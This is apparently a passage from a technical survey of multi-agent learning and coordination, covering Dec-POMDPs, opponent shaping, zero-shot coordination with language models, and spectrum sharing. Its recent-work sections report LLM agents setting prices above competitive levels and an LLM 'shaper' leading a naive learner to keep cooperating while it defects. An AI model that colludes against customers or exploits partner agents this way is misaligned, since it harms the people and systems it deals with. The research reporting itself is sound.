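W is the value of a Dec-POMDP whose common reward is the weighted sum of the Rᵢ, so the planning methods for teams apply to it. If the agents can use a shared random signal to choose among joint policies, every efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent can do better without another doing worse, maximises W for some choice of weights. But the planner needs the weights, authority over every agent, and truthful reports of what each agent privately knows.

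At the junction, the driver with the larger weight goes first, so choosing the weights decides the dispute. The rewards can't determine the right weights, because they have no common scale. If we multiply all of driver 2's rewards by ten, driver 2 behaves exactly as before. But with equal weights, the two options no longer tie: the total is 31 if driver 2 goes first and 13 if driver 1 does. The same question of what counts as fair arises when rival transmitters share a radio band.

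Authority matters because an agent can lose out if it is the only one to adopt the summed reward as its goal. Suppose player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma maximises the sum of both rewards while player 2 maximises its own. Cooperating raises the sum by 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 1 cooperates. Player 2 defects, so player 1 receives −3 and player 2 receives 0. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, consider a version in which one of two language-model agents receives the summed payoff, and report the same lopsided equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues note that developers cannot turn the agents' separate problems into one global learning problem if they have to build the agents separately.

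Agents with different goals may also have reason to lie. Suppose two firms' drones need the same landing pad. Landing first is worth 10 to an urgent drone and 4 to any other, and landing second is worth nothing. Each drone is independently urgent with probability ½, and only its owner knows whether it is. A controller that maximises the total value asks whether each drone is urgent, lets the urgent one land first, and tosses a coin if the answers match. With honest answers, the average total is 8.5. But if the other drone's answer is honest, a drone that isn't urgent gets 1 on average by admitting it and 3 by claiming to be urgent. If both always claim urgency, the controller can't tell which drone is urgent, and the average total falls to 7.

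Payments can remove the incentive to claim urgency falsely. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the drone that lands pays the value the other reported, so a false claim loses 1.5 on average. Garrido-Merchán pairs this rule with the counterfactual baselines that some multi-agent learners use to judge one agent's contribution. Collecting the payments again requires someone with authority over both firms.

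A weighted sum is therefore much better suited to a fleet with one owner than to rival firms.

### Learning on one surface or two

Different goals also change what happens when agents learn by gradient steps. Suppose agent 1 controls a number x, agent 2 controls a number y, and both want to increase f = xy. With step size η, they update at the same time:

x ← x + ηy

y ← y + ηx

If they start at x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1, f rises at every step and reaches 1.65 after ten steps. Both agents are trying to increase the same function, so f is a potential in the sense of potential games.

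Now suppose agent 2 wants to increase −xy instead. Only one sign changes:

x ← x + ηy

y ← y − ηx

The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither agent can gain by moving alone. The squared distance from it after one step is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The distance therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. With η = 0.1, the agents are 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium after 100 steps and have circled it about one and a half times. With smaller steps, the distance grows more slowly but still grows. If the agents take turns, with agent 2 responding to the new x, they circle at roughly the same distance forever.

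Each agent correctly follows the gradient of its own objective, but no single function has both updates as its gradient. Combining the two objectives, xy and −xy, in a weighted sum doesn't help. The sum is zero everywhere if the weights are equal, and any other weighting favors one agent's objective.

Matching pennies is a game of this kind. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities ½ + x and ½ + y, their average payoffs are 4xy and −4xy. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners, which treat the other player as fixed, on a repeated version of the game. None of their 50 runs with exact gradients ended at the equilibrium, where both players show heads half the time. The learners drifted to almost deterministic strategies, which are easy to exploit.

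### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

An agent could instead reason about what the other is likely to do. Nair and colleagues' multi-agent belief covers the other agent's history but assumes that its policy is known, which is unlikely between rivals. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, in 2005 to include uncertainty about the policy too. Agent i's hidden state is a pair from

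ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ

where S contains the states of the environment and Mⱼ the possible models of agent j. Some models are simple, such as one in which j acts at random. Others, called intentional models, give j its own beliefs and rewards and assume that it acts rationally on them. After each step, agent i uses every model to predict what j did and gives more weight to the models that fit what it observed. It also updates the beliefs inside each model for whatever j may have seen.

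Agent j's beliefs may include beliefs about agent i, so intentional models bring back the infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs, and exact solutions are computable only in the limit. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) therefore uses finitely nested I-POMDPs. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the environment and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which simple or level-0 model fits the other agent, and each further level adds another layer of beliefs.

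Suppose the two drivers meet at one junction after another, and each thinks only about the junction in front of it. Driver 1, at level 1, believes that driver 2 is equally likely to be cautious, going 10% of the time, or pushy, going 90% of the time. Going would average 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 3 = −3.5 and waiting 0.5, so driver 1 waits. If driver 2 waits too, driver 1 becomes 90% confident that driver 2 is cautious and now expects it to go with probability 18% at the next junction. Going there averages 0.66 and waiting 0.18, so driver 1 goes. But if driver 2 reasons the same way, both wait at the first junction, then both go at the second and crash.

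A level-2 driver expects the other driver to be level-1 and to wait at the first junction, so it goes immediately. A level-1 driver that sees this concludes that the other driver is pushy and keeps waiting from then on. But two level-2 drivers crash at the first junction, because each expects the other to wait. No level is right against every partner, and an agent that reasons further ahead than its partner can do as badly as one that does not reason far enough.

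Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that I-POMDP solutions are at least as good as those of a POMDP that treats the other agent as noise, and usually better. The junction example does not contradict this, because the comparison relies on the agent's own models of the other agent, which were wrong in that example. Researchers still use the framework. For example, *AutoToM* (2025) applies the framework's levels to questions about what one person thinks another believes.

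### Shaping what the other agent learns

The level-2 driver gains by influencing what the other driver comes to expect. Opponent shaping applies this idea to learning. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies. A naive learner climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as if θ₂ were fixed. Foerster and colleagues' method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), climbs

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

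Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, so Δθ₂ is the step a naive opponent would take next. If both agents use step size η, agent 1's update is approximately

θ₁ ← θ₁ + η∇₁V₁ + η²(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The term with η is the naive update. In the term with η², ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how changing agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's next step, and ∇₂V₁ describes how much agent 1 would gain from a change in that step.

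For the agents doing gradient ascent on xy and −xy, the new term subtracts η²x from agent 1's update and η²y from agent 2's. With η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium now shrinks by about half a percent per step, to 61% of its starting value after 100 steps. In Foerster and colleagues' matching pennies experiment, pairs of LOLA agents using exact gradients played the equilibrium 98.8% of the time.

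In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player that rewards cooperation with cooperation gives a naive opponent a reason to learn to cooperate. LOLA takes this benefit into account, while naive learning ignores it. These are the average rewards per round:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Reward of player 1 | Reward of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
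| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Pairs of naive learners learned to defect, while pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat. A second-order learner, which models its opponent as a LOLA learner, did worse against LOLA than an ordinary LOLA learner did.

These agents could read each other's policy parameters, which rivals would not normally allow. Foerster and colleagues also tested a coin-collecting game in which taking the other player's coins counts as defection. LOLA pairs took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour. The method is also inconsistent, because two LOLA agents each assume that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) reports that this can push them away from a stable point they had already reached. *LOQA* (2024) lists several successors to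 LOLA that try to fix such faults.

### Recent work on social dilemmas

Meulemans and colleagues have an agent observe many episodes in a row, so that it sees the effects of the other agent's learning without reading that agent's parameters. If the other agent's learning rule is fixed, the first agent faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes the other agent's policy parameters. Single-agent methods are then valid again, but only for one agent at a time, because if both agents do this, neither faces a fixed learning rule.

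Garcia Segura and colleagues tried a similar approach with a small language model, the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. A naive learner updated its policy after every 20 rounds. The other agent, called the shaper, updated only after five such episodes, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. These are average rewards per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
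|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken (like the junction) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, but the shaper led it to keep cooperating while the shaper defected. Extra information alone did not have this effect.

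In the stag hunt, both players earn most if they hunt a stag together, but either can hunt a hare alone for a smaller, certain reward. Nine out of ten naive pairs settled for hares, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stags. Shaping also led to mutual cooperation in a modified prisoner's dilemma that rewarded the shaper most for that outcome. A shaper can therefore exploit or help its partner, depending on the shaper's rewards. The experiments used one small model, and the agents could only choose between two moves, so it is unclear how far the results apply to larger models that can negotiate in words.

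Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got both agents to cooperate without giving either a special role. Their agents, which were sequence models rather than language models, played half of their training episodes against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. The agents learned to cooperate in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma under both learning algorithms tried. When they trained only with another learner, or were told who their opponent was, they ended up defecting.

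Weis and colleagues traced the cause in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent during an episode and adapt to it. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that agent learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapted. When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more.

This is good evidence that separate learners can escape mutual defection without sharing rewards or parameters. But the researchers chose the mix of opponents for both agents, and rival developers might not choose a similar one. The fixed length of the game is another weakness. In every equilibrium, players who know that a prisoner's dilemma ends after 100 rounds defect throughout. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough to approximate an endless game for their small networks, but more capable agents might learn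 to exploit the last rounds.

### Planning against another team

Competition also makes planning harder. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity*, consider two teams of k agents in a POSG. They ask whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the second team does:

∃ π₁, …, πₖ ∀ πₖ₊₁, …, π₂ₖ : V₁ > 0, …, Vₖ > 0

Without opponents, only the "there exist" part remains, and the problem is NEXP-complete. With at least two agents on each team, the problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a NEXP algorithm can solve if it can get instant answers to questions in NP. The algorithm guesses the first team's policies, then has to check that no reply defeats them. The proof extends the tiling puzzle that Bernstein and colleagues used for a single team. The first team now has to tile a square so that the second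 team cannot tile another square starting from the first square's last row.

Competing teams are hard to analyse even in a one-shot game with nothing hidden. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, complete the following picture for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

| Sides | Complexity of finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|
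| One player against one | P |
| A team against one player | CLS-complete |
| A team against a team, even two against two | PPAD-complete |

The complexity classes PPAD and CLS contain problems that always have a solution but no known polynomial-time method. PPAD includes finding an equilibrium of a general game, and CLS is the part of PPAD whose problems can also be solved by local search, such as following a gradient. For a team against one opponent, *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2022) gives a method whose running time grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks, even when the game has several states. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no such method exists for two players against two unless P = PPAD.

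Treating each team as a single controller would reduce a two-against-two game to an easy one-against-one game, but the controllers could act in ways the real teams cannot. Suppose two teammates each pick 0 or 1, and win 1 if their picks match and an opponent fails to guess the number. A controller can pick one random number for both and win half the time. Teammates who choose separately can guarantee a win only a quarter of the time, by each tossing a coin. In a Dec-POMDP, a shared random signal adds no value for agents with full memory, but here it doubles the winnings the team can guarantee. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) explains that even with such a signal, private information can make the team's best plan against a single opponent NP-hard to find.

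### Two views on modelling many AI systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, recommend the Dec-POMDP as a ready-made framework for studying the safety of several AI systems that serve a common purpose. They count systems as separate when each processes information quickly within itself but has only narrow links to the others. They warn against treating such a group as a single agent, because this hides the problem of dividing responsibilities and balancing each system's autonomy against how well the group works. With a Dec-POMDP, researchers can state exactly what a coordination protocol should achieve, try to prove that the protocol achieves it, and test it with existing learning methods.

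*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) argues that alignment is a social process rather than a fixed target. In one example, AI agents deliver medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All four want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents also influence one another as they negotiate, so the paper argues that alignment continues after deployment.

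The evidence comes largely from studies of human groups, and it is uncertain how well findings about conformity or status apply to software. It also includes a more direct example, in which language-model agents setting prices for competing sellers kept those prices above competitive levels. A common reward equal to the sum of the sellers' profits would not have solved this problem, because the best joint policy would be to charge monopoly prices. The model also has to include the customers' interests, which the sellers have no reason to add.

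Critch and Krueger recommend Dec-POMDPs for systems that serve one person or institution, while the aid agents serve four, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. For a single owner's fleet, a common reward is a natural starting point, and Critch and Krueger suggest adding uncertainty about what that reward should be. For several owners, a common reward can still be used to measure how much the agents lose by acting separately. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the best total is −2 per round, and naive learners get about −4.

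A POSG can represent the four parties' different goals, but its reward functions are fixed, so it does not directly capture goals that change as the agents interact. A modeller could include each party's current preferences in the state, but would still have to decide whether to judge the outcome by each party's initial or final preferences.

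## When separately built agents share a goal but no convention

A common reward removes conflict over goals, but it does not specify how agents should interpret each other. Suppose two developers each train a pair of agents for the same task, and both pairs find an optimal joint policy. An agent from one pair may still fail badly when working with an agent from the other, because the two policies can rely on different conventions. A convention is an arbitrary agreement, such as what a signal means, that works only if all the agents share it.

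### Self-play and cross-play

Let π = ⟨π₁, π₂⟩ and ρ = ⟨ρ₁, ρ₂⟩ be joint policies from two separate training runs. The self-play score of the first is V(π₁, π₂), the value it earns with the partner it trained with. The cross-play score mixes the runs and averages over both ways of assigning the roles:

½ × [V(π₁, ρ₂) + V(ρ₁, π₂)]

*ConventionPlay* (2026) uses a table of such scores to identify conventions. It treats a convention as a set of policies, any two of which can cooperate successfully. The sets may overlap, because an adaptable policy can follow more than one convention.

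Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask how developers should train agents to work with partners they have never trained with. In this setting, called zero-shot coordination, the developers can agree on a general training method, but not on how to play any particular game.

A game with ten levers shows why ordinary training fails. Two players each pull one lever and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1, but players from two separate runs match only one time in nine, so their average reward together (the cross-play score) is 0.11. They could have earned 0.9 by both pulling the one lever that differs from the rest, but neither run would choose it.

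### Other-play

Other-play changes the partner that an agent trains with. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game's rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest V(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises

E[V(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a randomly chosen symmetry. In practice, each agent sees and acts on the game through its own random relabelling in every training episode. A policy of pulling the third lever now earns only 0.11 in training, because the relabelling sends the partner to any of the nine. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so it stays where it is and other-play learns to pull it.

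Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. The game's symmetries are the ways of swapping colours. Twelve self-play agents with various network designs averaged 23.97 with their training partners (self-play) and 2.52 with each other (cross-play). Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Adding a training task in which agents predicted whether their cards were playable raised the cross-play score to 22.07.

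Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 and 9.15 respectively. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so a good cross-play score between runs of one program is weak evidence that an agent can work with strangers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) uses a stricter test, pairing other-play agents that differ in implementation as well as seed.

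Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it cannot remove a convention that respects all of them. One Hanabi agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, but a new partner has no way to guess it.

### Cat and Dog

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game that isolates the problem of signalling. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, hidden from Bob by a wall. She can switch on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, remove the wall for a reward of −5, or end the game for a reward of 1. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the animal, for a reward of 10 if correct and −10 if wrong, or declines to guess, for a reward of 0.5. Alice and Bob share all rewards.

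| Alice's policy | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog | Bob ignores the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On" means cat | +10 | −10 | +0.5 |
| "On" means dog | −10 | +10 | +0.5 |
| Remove the wall | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Each signalling convention is a best joint policy, worth 10 in self-play. If Alice and Bob choose their conventions independently, they match half the time and earn 0 on average. Removing the wall guarantees 5, because Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly. If Bob relies on the light, signalling earns 20q − 10 on average, where q is the probability that Bob reads the signal as Alice means it. Alice should therefore signal only if q is above 75%.

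Off-belief learning finds the safe option without a list of symmetries. It changes what an agent infers from its partner's past actions. The agent interprets these as if they came from a fixed policy π⁰, usually one that acts at random, but it expects everyone to play well from now on. The value of a history hᵢ is therefore

Σ P(s, h₋ᵢ | hᵢ, π⁰) × V(s, h)

where the sum runs over the hidden states and the partner's possible histories, and V is the future reward if all agents follow the policy they are learning. During training, the program draws an imaginary hidden state from this distribution, plays the next moves from there and teaches the agent with the resulting rewards.

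In Cat and Dog, Bob treats the light as if Alice had switched it at random. The light then gives him no information and a guess is worth 0 on average, so he takes 0.5 for declining to guess. Alice expects this, so signalling is worth only 0.5. Ending the game is worth 1 and removing the wall is worth 5, so Alice removes the wall. If Alice instead expected Bob's future moves to be random too, removing the wall would be a waste and Alice would end the game for 1. Agents trained with that expectation ended the game in the experiments.

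Hu and colleagues prove that, in games where players take turns, off-belief learning has only one solution for a given π⁰ and a given amount of randomness in the policy. Developers who agree on those settings should therefore end up with compatible agents. They can also repeat the process, with the first solution as the new π⁰, so that agents begin to draw cautious inferences from each other's moves. These are average Hanabi scores:

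| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (older network design) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, one level | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, four levels | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A single level, with no conventions, already scores nearly 21. The guarantee fails if agents act simultaneously. When two agents each choose once, at the same time, and earn 1 for matching, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. The developers can put the moves in an artificial order, but then they have to agree on that order.

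### Language models with opposite "natural" conventions

Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they might share conventions without special training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine small games with two kinds of agent. A text agent reads a description of the game and chooses each action during play, while a code agent writes a program in advance that can play either role. The prompts explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high cross-play score.

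The code agents used GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives their average scores when a program played both roles, when it was paired with another program by the same model, and when it was paired with one by a different model. The last column gives the scores for pairs from different models when the prompt included a shared statement of principles.

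| Game | What makes it hard | Same program | Same model | Different models | Different models, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | The signal has no agreed meaning | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Ten-round signalling | Players can form a convention as they play | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| The same, with scrambled signals | The sender doesn't know which signal appears | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 43.7 |
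| Tiny Hanabi | One convention is best, but another looks natural | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Symmetric Tiny Hanabi | Two conventions are equally good | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Brittle bridge | The bridge breaks if both stay on it | −185 | −86 | −147 | −93 |
| Narrow tunnel | One player must give way | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 | −16.0 |
| Matrix game | Many pairs of choices pay equally | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
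| Scrambled levers | Each player sees different lever numbers | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

In Cat and Dog, programs written by different models scored slightly below 0, the score that random conventions would give. Some of the bridge programs failed even when they played both roles, so conventions were not the only difficulty.

Because of the expense, Hayler and colleagues used only GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast to run text agents on all nine games, and they paired each model with itself. In seven of the games, GPT-5.2 had serious coordination failures in 9% to 22% of episodes, and Grok had them in 4% to 53%. Both did well only in the tunnel and lever games.

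Text agents from different companies also played Cat and Dog together, and in one failed episode their written reasoning shows that they gave "on" opposite meanings. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning and that 5 was very safe. It still tried for 10, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, wrote that the natural convention was for "on" to mean dog, as a kind of warning, and guessed dog. Code agents often used alphabetical order but still disagreed, because some paired the first animal with "on", while others treated "off" as 0 and paired it with the cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

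To test whether a model shares a convention with itself, the researchers told each text agent that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time before being told this, but did so only about 5% of the time afterward. It otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, fell from over 95% to around 50% when the animal was a dog. Being told about the copy made the models more confident in a shared convention that they did not have.

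More capable models were not reliably better. In the original test, those two small models removed the wall almost every time, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always switched on the light. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.2 to 0.9, because its reasoning more often led it to conclude mistakenly that a convention existed. But among newer models, more reasoning raised the rate of removing the wall from 0% to 74% for Claude Opus 5 and from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6% to 11%, still far below that of the older GPT-5.2.

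Shared language helps in some games. In symmetric Tiny Hanabi, nearly all programs matched letters to numbers in order and scored close to the maximum of 10, whereas a method that ignores labels would choose the safe option, worth 8. But labels can conflict with rewards. In another game, players could match on a lever that gave a slightly higher reward than the others or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward.

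### A shared statement of principles

Other-play and off-belief learning rely on developers agreeing on a training method. Hayler and colleagues propose a counterpart for language models, a short text that every developer adds to the prompt. Their hand-written version tells an agent to reject any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different signalling code would work equally well, or whether two interchangeable players could swap roles.

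With this text, every pairing of four models scored exactly 5 in Cat and Dog, over five games per pairing. Without it, pairs of different models averaged 2.9. Worked examples from other games raised this to 4.8, but some pairings still averaged −1. Alice can secure the 5 alone by removing the wall, so in this game it would be enough for Alice's developer alone to adopt the principles, but not for Bob's.

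The principles can also make agents too cautious. In ten-round signalling, Alice can reveal the answer once and then establish a convention for the remaining rounds. Grok averaged 95.8 out of 100 with a copy of itself, but only 50 with the principles, because it lost points by revealing the answer every round. On the brittle bridge, Grok's failures rose from 14% to 30% as each agent waited for the other to go first. An automated search for better wording produced a shorter text that favours actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations. The shorter text worked better than the hand-written principles for Grok as a text agent, but neither version improved scores in a small form of Hanabi.

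### Teams whose members hold different facts

Agents that can talk freely could agree on a convention before they act. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this. Two agents received copies of the same 6 × 6 maze, each with about half the squares hidden, and had to agree on every move. The study compared three conditions for each of 32 models: one agent with the full map, one agent with both partial maps, and two copies of the model with one partial map each.

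Half the models solved the full maze almost perfectly. About a third did significantly worse when one agent had to combine the two partial maps, and nearly all did worse when two copies had to work together. The total information is the same in the last two conditions, so the difference between them is the effect of splitting the task between agents.

Some failures came from agents using different conventions. In one conversation, a Grok-3 agent gave coordinates as row and column, and its copy read them as column and row. The start and the goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which look the same either way, so the mistake was not obvious at first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini did better when o3 opened the conversation, averaging 0.77 rather than 0.62 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. o3 defined the coordinates in its first message when it opened, but partly copied its partner's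 looser style when it spoke second.

A second problem is that agents may fail to mention what only they know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* in which the facts known to every agent point to a wrong answer. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. Only one knows that the river is almost level with the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam is about to release water. The remaining two hold facts about a fire and a supply truck that rule out the tunnel. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

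Across 15 models, teams answered 30.1% of the tasks correctly after discussion, while single agents with all the facts answered 80.7%. The best team, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for a single copy with all the facts. People had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, where human groups scored 38.5% after discussion and individuals with all the facts scored 60.4%.

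The researchers then made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. Asking them to share everything was less effective, with accuracy reaching only 46.7% in a separate three-task test. With a simple procedure, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% on the original 18 tasks. For two rounds, each agent contributed one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then everyone summed up and voted. *AsymPuzl* (2025) also found that most agents did not share everything by default in a two-agent puzzle, although they could have.

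If agents cannot send everything, they have to choose what to send. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare sending a recommended action with sending a probability. Suppose three independent facts b₁, b₂ and b₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and action 1 is correct with probability

½ + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

Otherwise action 0 is correct. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. If b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1, the probability is 0.45, so the agents should choose action 0. They take turns to speak:

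| Speaker | Sending probabilities | Sending only actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70 | Action 1 |
| Bob | 0.55 | Action 1 |
| Alice | 0.45, so action 0 | Action 1 |

If Alice sees only Bob's action, she cannot tell whether his estimate is 0.55 or 0.85, since both lead to action 1. She therefore learns nothing about b₂, and the pair makes the wrong choice in a quarter of all cases. Probabilities help only if the receiver can trust them. In maze experiments, the probabilities that language models stated were often no more useful than actions. Performance consistently improved once the researchers corrected the probabilities so that, for example, an action rated at 70% was right about 70% of the time.

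### Training language-model teams

Developers who control the whole team can train it with the methods used for other Dec-POMDPs. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) treats each prompt as an observation and each complete response as an action. An agent's history is its conversation so far, which must fit in the model's context window.

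Long conversations make it hard for an agent to keep track of the task and its partners. The method gives each agent a small network that condenses structured local information into a summary and updates it every turn. During training, this network also learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partners' actions, using correct answers from the simulator. A centralised critic combines all the summaries to estimate the team's future reward. Each agent's policy takes its own summary as an extra input, and the rest is ordinary actor-critic training.

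The critic receives only the summaries, so it can be accurate only if the summaries keep everything that matters for future reward. After training, each agent acts on its own history and summary. Chen and colleagues report better results than ordinary actor-critic training on Minecraft, web-search and tool-use tasks, especially on tasks with many turns.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) leaves out the centralised critic, which it describes as resource-intensive and unstable for language models. It scores each joint episode by comparing the team's return with those of other episodes in the same batch, and uses that score to update every agent.

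Both methods train the team as a unit, so its members can develop private conventions, as the self-play agents in Hanabi did. Higher scores within the team are therefore no evidence that one of its agents could work with another developer's agent, which would take a cross-play test to show.

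## A worked case: radio networks sharing a band

Wi-Fi access points and mobile-phone base stations often transmit on the same radio channels, although different companies make them and nobody trains them together. Much of the 5 GHz band is unlicensed, so anyone may transmit there without reserving a frequency. In 2016, the mobile industry's standards body added rules for licensed assisted access (LAA), which lets 4G networks send some traffic over the band alongside Wi-Fi. NR-U does the same for 5G.

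### Why there is no common controller

Shih and Moraffah (2021), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Modelling for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider a single control centre for LAA and Wi-Fi impractical. Devices join and leave the band freely, so nobody has a list of them. The networks also use different protocols, which makes passing information between them difficult and resource-intensive. Sathya, Rochman and Ghosh (2021) point out in *Hidden-nodes in coexisting LAA & Wi-Fi* that LAA and Wi-Fi devices cannot decode each other's packets. Each device can only sense how much energy is on the channel at its own location, and its readings are sometimes wrong.

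These devices are separate in all three ways. Each device has its own observations, each manufacturer chooses and updates its own software, and each operator wants capacity for its own customers, although all the operators lose when transmissions collide.

### Two transmitters and one channel

Suppose two transmitters share one channel, and time is divided into slots, each long enough for one packet. A packet gets through only if exactly one transmitter sends in that slot. A single controller would have them alternate, which uses every slot and gives each transmitter half.

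Without a controller or any memory, each transmitter can only send with some fixed probability. If both use the same probability p, exactly one sends in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of slots. This is highest at p = ½, where half the slots succeed, a quarter contain a collision and a quarter stay empty. If one transmitter always sends and the other never does, every slot succeeds, but the silent transmitter gets nothing, and the two would have to agree on which one stays silent.

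For N identical transmitters, the formula in Chou, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Fairness-Guided DQN-Based TXOP Control for NR-U/Wi-Fi Coexistence*, gives the fraction of slots with exactly one sender as

Np(1 − p)^(N − 1)

The best choice is p = 1/N, which gives a success rate of 41% for five transmitters and 39% for ten. The rate tends to 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. The transmitters need to know N to set p this way. If ten of them kept using p = ½, only about 1% of slots would succeed.

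Two transmitters with memory and a shared rule can use almost every slot, provided they can hear what happened in each one. Each sends with probability ½ until exactly one of them sends, and from then on they take turns, starting with the one that stayed silent. The random phase lasts two slots on average, and they waste no slots after it. But this rule is a convention, so it works only if both transmitters follow it.

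### Listen before talk

Wi-Fi and LAA follow similar rules, which engineers call listen-before-talk:

1. A transmitter senses the channel for a short initial period, 34 microseconds for Wi-Fi and 43 for LAA in Shih and Moraffah's simulation.
2. It draws a random whole number between 0 and a limit, the contention window.
3. It counts down by one for every 9 microseconds in which the channel is idle, and pauses whenever the channel is busy.
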